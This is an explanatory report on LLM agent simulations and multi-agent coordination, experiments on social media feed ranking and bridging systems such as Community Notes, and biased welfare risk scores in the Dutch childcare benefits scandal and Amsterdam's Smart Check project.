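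Real echo chambers also depend on who knows whom, so some sensitivity to the network is reasonable. But results can also change with the layout of a persona prompt, which should not matter. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play a game in which each could cooperate or exploit the other. With GPT-5.2, writing the same persona as a descriptive list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The difference was similar with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about one point with DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) found that interaction can amplify or dampen these effects, depending on the model and the change, so testing agents individually would not be enough to find such problems.

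### One agent for each person or one for everyone

If AI delegates negotiated a city budget for real residents, communication failures between the delegates could cost people money. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a non-political version of this problem in 77 scenarios where AI agents had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

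The coordinator usually did better than teams of agents that could message one another. When sharing a computing budget, such teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams often stalled. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, but could see it when it acted in only 47% to 67%. A delegate could therefore understand what its resident wants and still fail her because another agent acted before reading the delegate's message.

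Better procedures solved much of the problem. Clearer instructions for the clinic's agents raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Preventing agents from completing an order until they had read their messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases.

These results do not strongly support giving one AI system control of a public budget. In the computing and software scenarios, the researchers decided in advance how much each task was worth, but residents disagree about how much each use of public money is worth. A single coordinator's bias would also affect everyone at once.

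### Testing a policy on simulated citizens

In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues used six AI models to simulate the process with 498 agents based on survey records from the time. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before a three-day deliberation and 59.2% after it. The simulated debates moved support by up to 18 points, and with every model a majority of agents ended up against resuming. A government that relied on any of these models would have expected the panel to reject the reactors, and its prediction would have been far more accurate if it had assumed that deliberation would change nothing.

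All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so they did not lack the answer. The simulated debate was much simpler than the real one, which included expert presentations and moderators, and each persona was described by only five details. But *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion after comparing LLMs with people recruited online.

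A minor setting can change what a simulation appears to show about a policy. Sarangi and colleagues used a simulation to test whether recommender systems make users more active than a chronological feed does. They found no meaningful difference when each agent was limited to 12 actions per round, but when the limit was 20, agents averaged 16.9 actions with one recommender and 15.6 with the chronological feed. Prompts that encouraged more realistic behaviour then cut activity to as few as two actions and narrowed or removed the difference. A regulator could therefore get either result, and one who already favoured a policy could keep the version that supported it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns against assuming good intent and calls for explicit conditions on when simulations may inform important decisions.

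Researchers often validate simulations by judging whether they look realistic. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies relied solely on subjective judgements. Before using a simulation to predict reactions to a street closure, a city should check that the agents' starting opinions match those of real residents in each group. In the Korean survey tests, the six models were off by 23 to 31 points on average.

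The city should then compare changes in the agents' opinions with changes among real people who discussed the same question. If agents that cannot see one another's messages give the same result, the simulation does not show what discussion would do. To test predictions about the closure itself, the city would need results from similar closures elsewhere, preferably ones too recent to be in the model's training data. The simulation should predict those results better than a forecast of no change, across different models and prompt layouts.

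Finding possible objections is a less demanding use of simulations. *Augur* (2026) compared simulated reactions to product and policy changes with what the public had said in 16 real cases. The simulations included 67% to 90% of the concerns that people raised, depending on which AI model judged the match. This measure does not count concerns that appeared only in the simulation or show how many people shared each real one. A city could still use a list of simulated concerns to prepare questions about the street closure for its residents.

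## How feed ranking spreads divisive content

Experiments that change what real users see in their social media feeds show that ranking by engagement gives people angrier and more hostile posts than date order does. They also show that moving hostile posts down makes users feel slightly warmer towards the other party. But switching the algorithm off did not change users' political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X.

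### How a feed orders posts

A platform first picks candidate posts for each user, some from accounts she follows and others from accounts she doesn't. A model then predicts how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). As in the earlier example of the council notice, the platform then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results to score each post, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

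The user's reactions then become training data for the next version of the model. If she replies to a few angry posts because they were the first ones she saw, the model will predict more replies to angry posts and rank such posts higher.

A post that angers one side can get a high ranking score for users on both sides. In an invented example, a like counts for 1 point and a repost or reply for 10. The feed could show a driver and a cyclist either a map of a new cycle path or a post attacking cyclists.

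| Post and reader | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, either reader | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.30 |
| Attack, driver | 12% | 5% | 1% | 0.72 |
| Attack, cyclist | 0% | 1% | 6% | 0.70 |

The driver reposts the attack because he agrees with it, and the cyclist replies because she is furious. Both actions count as interest in the score, so the attack comes first in both feeds. A platform can subtract points when users click "show less", but Milli and colleagues note that people give this kind of feedback far less often than they engage.

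*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that references to opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. However, sharing figures alone can't show how much the ranking algorithm adds, because some people choose to follow hostile accounts.

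### What users see and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 to separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They also felt a little happier.

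Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they preferred the chronological feed's political posts to the algorithm's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what users wanted overall, but a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

One possible remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want, but this could make a feed more like an echo chamber as well as more pleasant. Milli and colleagues tried it with the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, and the resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

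The researchers avoided this problem with a small change, favouring posts without hostility towards political opponents when users wanted several posts equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side. A platform could choose from far more than 20 posts, so it might also find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

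Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each post, which doesn't show whether the posts had a lasting effect on their attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this with 4,965 active US users of X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

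Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it separately from the effect of switching it off for people who had. The table shows each effect as the percentage-point difference from similar users who stayed on their original feed.

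| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

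The first row covers issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm on raised the average from 37.8% to 42.5%, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. This result applies only to the about 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarization (hostility toward the other party) or on which party users identified with. Users who switched it on did become more conservative on some issues, so the result is better evidence of political bias in the feed than of division.

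The researchers also compared the posts participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

This slant may not have been deliberate. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever drew attention, which in this setting happened to be conservative. The same method might favour a different side in another country.

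People who turn the algorithm off still follow and read the accounts it introduced them to, which helps explain why switching it off did not reverse its effect. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The new follows also made posts from conservative accounts 60% more common in what people who switched it on would see in chronological order.

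However, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for age, education and other background details did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to be sure.

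### Why the Meta experiments found no change

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on experiments that changed users' feeds for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The participants spent much less time on both platforms, but their political knowledge, affective polarization and positions on issues did not change significantly.

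The chronological feed was not clearly better or worse than the algorithmic one. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Any benefit from less abuse may have offset the harm from less reliable information. Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. Polarization did not change in either experiment.

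In a third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber theory directly. For part of a sample of 23,377 users, they reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the results ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way, so people did not see much more from the other side.

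Facebook was less of an echo chamber than critics feared. About half of what the median user saw came from politically like-minded sources, and 15% came from sources with opposing politics. Only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, which limits how much changing the ranking could affect political views.

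The Meta results are compatible with those from X. Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in attitudes when it was switched off. If years of algorithmic ranking had already influenced whom Facebook users followed and what they believed, three months without it might make little difference. X and Facebook also differ in how much politics they carry, so switching the algorithm on might have had a smaller effect on Facebook, though nobody has tested this.

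Meta also changed the algorithm during the experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually restrictive version of the algorithm. This mostly affects their finding on untrustworthy content, but it may also have hidden some effect on attitudes. Platforms rarely announce such changes, although EU law could give researchers more access to check for them.

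An effect too small to detect in one person's feed might still matter across a country. Cunningham, a former Facebook and Twitter data scientist, calculates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the effect on affective polarization in the Meta experiments was less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization in the United States rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But each experiment lasted only weeks or months and changed the feeds of individuals, not those of their friends and families. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger. If the effect in the experiments was close to 0.03, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, a large part of the 40-year rise.

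Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Other countries with social media have not seen a similar rise.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a feed to date order changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) reports an experiment that changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. A browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. An LLM checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation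 between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down. Others saw extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had a comparison group whose feed did not change.

| Effect compared with an unchanged feed | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
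|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term trend in US polarization. That is a large change for one week, but the participants were partisans who saw plenty of politics on X a few months before an election. The researchers last measured warmth the day after the experiment, when the effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared. The effect on warmth may have faded later too, as a similar effect did after conversations with chatbots from the other party.

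Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as moving 85 down in the feed. One possible reason is that the added posts all attacked the other side, while some of those moved down would have attacked the reader's own side. Another is that the first few hostile posts a person sees each day matter most. The margins of error are too wide to say much more.

In this study, showing people fewer hostile posts did not significantly reduce likes, reposts or time spent on X. Hostile posts did not attract more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts as a whole attracted more than posts on other subjects. This suggests that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

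### Ranking by approval across groups

A platform that ranks hostile posts lower must still decide what to show instead. One option is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

| Post | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on cyclists | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.08 |
| Proposal for a safer junction | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0.18 |

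Ranking by average approval puts the attack first. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates, as the consultation website Polis does, favours the proposal. If m is the average approval and d is how far each group is from that average, then:

Product = (m + d) × (m − d) = m² − d²

The first term rewards popularity and the second penalises disagreement. For the attack, m is 0.45 and d is 0.35, so the product is 0.2025 − 0.1225 = 0.08. The groups don't have to agree completely for a post to score well. A post with 60% approval in one group and 30% in the other would score 0.18, slightly above the proposal's unrounded score.

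To use this rule, a platform has to know which users usually disagree and what each group thinks of a post. It can ask people, infer their views from past behaviour or have an AI system predict them.

### Tests on Facebook, X and Reddit

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 US users of Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and used a browser extension to change people's feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

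| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes | Not significant |
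| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Diverse Approval is the ranking closest to the two-group example. It used an LLM to judge what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, so it may have made some of the same errors as a simulated electorate. It was not significantly worse than the other rankings, and all five estimates pointed towards less polarization. But the two clearest successes came from moving abuse down the feed and adding reliable news. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for changing what feeds contain than for ranking by approval across groups.

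The combined effect equals 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small enough to be consistent with the Meta experiments, and part of it came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points, but empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. Knowledge of the news did not change significantly either, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

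The new rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform may therefore be able to reduce polarization without losing users' attention. However, people reported slightly worse experiences overall, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because these two showed them posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow.

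Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also changed what people read without changing the incentives for politicians and other prolific posters. Some of them might plausibly write fewer insults if those insults stopped reaching large audiences, but only a platform could test this.

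### Community Notes

Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch, is the best-known bridging system in use. It annotates posts rather than ranking feeds. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and they rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings find it helpful. X judges this with a statistical model that separates how helpful a note is in general from how much it appeals to people with a particular viewpoint.

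The separation matters when one side supplies most of the ratings. Suppose 90 people from group A and ten from group B rate a note, and 80% of group A and 10% of group B approve of it. A simple count gives 73% approval, but weighting the groups equally gives 45%. If a note needed more than 50% to appear, the support of one group alone would not be enough, because unanimous approval from A and none from B would average 50%. The real model is more complicated, but it works on a similar principle.

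Stray and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on Birdwatch that found such notes could improve readers' understanding and reduce the spread of misinformation. This is encouraging for fact-checking, but it doesn't show that the same approach would make a feed less divisive. A note can correct a false claim about immigrants without making anyone feel warmer towards the other party.

### Delay, manipulation and unwelcome truths

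Waiting for approval from both sides takes time. The first people to see a post are often the author's followers, who mostly agree with it, so a platform may know little about how the other side will react. If a false post gets 80% of its views before a note appears, even a note that stopped all further sharing could prevent only the remaining 20%. A feed can avoid the delay by predicting reactions, as Diverse Approval did, but its ranking then depends on how accurate the predictions are.

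Bridging also gives people a reason to misrepresent which side they are on. In the earlier example, a rise of one percentage point in group B's approval of the attack increases the attack's score eight times as much as the same rise in group A's approval. If each group has 1,000 members, about 155 fake accounts that passed as members of B and approved of the attack would put the attack ahead of the proposal. Real users could also push the proposal below the attack if a little over half of the B members who liked it agreed to withhold their approval. Judging users by a long record of ratings makes both tactics harder, because a fake account must first behave like a member of the other group for some time.

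The most serious objection is that some true and important posts will never appeal to both sides. An accurate report that a popular mayor misused public money might get approval from 85% of her opponents and 15% of her supporters. Its score would be 0.13, below the 0.18 for the safer junction. Posts by a minority protesting against unfair treatment could also rank low if most other people would prefer not to hear about it. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it, but a ranking that rewards agreement could easily do some of both.

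A platform could limit this damage by ranking opinions by their approval across groups and factual reports by the reliability of their source. Add News worked roughly like this, and it reduced polarization at least as much as any other ranking in the experiment. However, it used outside experts' ratings to choose its 95 news sources, and a platform that did the same for millions of users would face constant argument over who those experts should be.

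## How automated casework repeats past discrimination

Residents can't opt out of a risk score that their city uses to decide whose benefit claims to investigate. Agencies build these scores from past cases, so a score can repeat any discrimination in those cases. The Dutch tax office treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk during a scandal in which it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amsterdam later spent years trying to build a fair risk score for welfare, then dropped it after a live trial revealed new biases.

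### How past cases become a score

A risk score rates a new claim by how closely it resembles past claims in which officials found errors. If people who had moved home frequently made more of the recorded errors, a new applicant for rent assistance who has moved frequently will get a higher score.

The records can be biased because officials find errors only in the claims they check. Suppose 10% of immigrants' claims and 10% of everyone else's contain errors, but officials check 40% of the immigrants' claims and 20% of the others. They will record errors in 4% of immigrants' claims and 2% of other people's. If a model is trained on these records with every unchecked claim labelled correct, it will rate immigrants' claims as twice as likely to contain errors. Training only on checked claims avoids this mistake, but the model can still reproduce prejudice if officials judged the same slip more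 harshly when an immigrant made it.

Deleting nationality from the data may not prevent discrimination, because other details can stand in for it. A postcode may reveal ethnic origin, and frequent moves may indicate poverty. Some agencies have used sensitive details openly. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three tiers partly by gender and care obligations, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026).

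Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. An agency may want to find fraud but have records only of incorrect forms, and a model trained on those may mostly find people who struggle with forms. Police records have a similar flaw, since arrests depend on where officers patrol as well as on where people commit crimes. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Lum and Isaac on PredPol, a crime-prediction system that marked mostly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots and then used arrests there as new training data.

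### A feedback loop between two districts

Ensign et al. (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a predictive policing system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Benefit checks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 10% of claims break the rules in both the north and the south of a city, but officials, out of habit, make 600 of their 1,000 yearly checks in the north.

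| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in year 1 | 600 | 400 |
| Violations found in year 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Year 2 checks, if the split follows violations found | 600 | 400 |
| Year 2 checks, if all go to the district with more violations | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total violations on record after year 2 under the all-or-nothing rule | 160 | 40 |

If the city divides its checks in proportion to the violations found, the north will on average account for 60% of the violations and receive 60% of the checks every year. The imbalance never corrects itself, and the totals make the north look 50% worse than the south. If the city sends every check to the district with more recorded violations, the south gets none from the second year on. This would continue even if the south's true violation rate tripled, because the city would record no violations there without checks.

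A small real difference can make proportional allocation run away too. Suppose the north's true rate is 12% and the south's is 10%, and each year's violations determine the next year's split. The ratio of northern to southern checks then grows by a factor of 12/10 each year:

Ratio after n years = 1.5 × 1.2ⁿ

After ten years the ratio is 9.3, so a difference of two percentage points has given the north about 90% of the checks. Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by the public can weaken the loop but not remove it. They solved this by changing the data that enters the system so that it could learn the true rates.

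In the original example, the city could divide violations by checks and see that both districts had the same violation rate, since 60/600 and 40/400 are both 10%. But this works only if both districts still get checks and officials choose claims at random within each. Once a risk score selects the claims, the rate describes only people with high scores.

The city could therefore make 200 of its 1,000 checks at random, 100 in each district. It would expect to find ten violations in each. The standard error for one year would be √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, so the measured rate in a district could easily be 7% or 13%. With five years of checks combined, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points.

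Random checks may find fewer violations than checks selected using the score. If score-based checks found violations 20% of the time and random checks about 10%, switching 200 checks a year to random selection would find about 20 fewer violations. Random checks also can't correct biased judgements, because an official who is harsher on northern claims will find more violations there in a random sample too.

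### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later, so poorer parents had more to repay if officials rejected their claims.

From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning risk model, which it had developed by comparing past correct and incorrect applications. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection regulator's decision to fine the finance minister, explains that the model scored all applications each month on dozens of indicators, and that staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The minister said the tax office had included this indicator because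 of findings from earlier checks, and admitted that it had no objective basis.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who qualified, because foreigners living legally in the Netherlands could claim the benefit. The regulator said an indicator that also covered residence status would have been more accurate and less intrusive. It ruled that using nationality was discriminatory.

Tax office staff also used nationality without the model. After one fraud alert in 2014, they pulled the records of all 6,074 benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality, some of whom may also have been Dutch. The alert had concerned only 120 to 150 people, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The regulator found no evidence in the office's searches that nationality helped to detect organised fraud.

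The risk model can explain only part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 8,400 from 2013 to the end of 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused. Much of the harm came from what officials did after selecting someone, whether or not they had used the model. They could reclaim every payment a family had received because of a missing signature. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the tax office automatically recorded intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments. The office was also under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

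The model made these mistakes harder to challenge. Staff who reviewed an application could not see why it had a high score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International describes families losing their homes, jobs and marriages, and says the harm fell disproportionately on immigrants and people on low incomes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), though this figure does not show how many removals the scandal caused.

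A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 for the unlawful use of nationality data. In 2022 it imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

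In many cases, compensating parents has taken longer than the fraud checks took to harm them. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000 and had completed the last full assessments of individual cases by February 2026, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). But by June more than 20,000 parents had claimed for additional losses, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims in all. It aimed to settle them by the end of 2027. By October it looked likely to miss that target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). In September, the foundation that most parents had chosen to handle their claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, Dagblad010 reported. The budget for the whole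 operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

Some of this money may have gone to the wrong people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal documents. The responsible minister rejected the figure, saying records of letters sent to parents can't show who was a victim. She also refused to reopen settled cases, which spares parents another investigation but leaves the true number unknown.

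### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam began designing a risk score called Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers screened welfare applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials would still make every final decision, and the city trained them to guard against automation bias, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register.

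The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 details, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file, but left out nationality, gender and age. The designers also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that is relatively easy to inspect, so staff could see which details had raised an applicant's score.

The city consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who persuaded it to drop some details, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A rough calculation supports this concern. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a model that caught 80% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of the other applicants would flag 24 people correctly and 97 wrongly.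 The city could reply that Smart Check was also meant to find honest errors, which are more common and can leave people in debt if not caught early.

In the first test, investigators rechecked recent applications without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that, even with nationality left out, the algorithm was still 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

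The city then reweighted the training data. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

These gains disappeared when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding cases that merited investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the project that November because it could not rule out that the model discriminated. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

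The model's scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants because more than half the cases in its training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the trial was fairly small, but the city could not know whether the next 1,600 applications would show a third pattern.

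### Why fairness measures conflict

Smart Check's first test shows how the same model can look biased against either group. The table uses Lighthouse Reports' figures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
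| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but the model's flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. Someone who looked only at the last row could argue that the city should treat Dutch applicants more leniently.

The measures disagree because officials had judged different shares of the two groups to merit investigation. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the share of people who needed no investigation:

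False positive rate = false positive share / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the group whose cases merited investigation. It is about 47% for Dutch applicants (1 − 13.7/25.9) and about 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. If 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, and the city wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have a 0.15/0.53 = 28% chance of getting one. For a non-Dutch applicant who needed none, the chance would be 0.15/0.40 = 38%. If the city instead gave both a 30% chance, it would wrongly flag 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all non-Dutch ones.

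No adjustment can make all four rows equal while p differs, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. A more accurate model could still reduce the errors for both groups, so the conflict doesn't justify using a poor one. The false positive rate is probably the best of these measures for protecting individuals, because it compares people who did nothing to justify an investigation. The city's measure also depends on how many other members of their group did something to justify one.

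Except for the share of applicants flagged, these measures treat officials' judgements as correct, so they can't detect prejudice in those judgements, which the city admitted were subjective. If officials were too quick to decide that non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, the true gap is smaller than the measured one between 47% and 60%, and some flags counted as correct were unfair.

Correcting bias on one characteristic can also worsen it on another. Amsterdam's reweighting by nationality widened the gap between parents and people without children, a difference the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women. The city could test more combinations of characteristics, but each group would include fewer people, making the results less certain.

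### Whether caseworkers are fairer

Ending Smart Check did not end biased screening, because the city went back to its caseworkers. Unusually, it had tested them too.

| Who screened applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, live trial | Dutch | Women |

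The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. After reweighting, it looked fairer than the caseworkers in tests, but in the live trial its errors were biased in the same direction as theirs. The trial can't show which was worse, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no caseworker results to compare it with.

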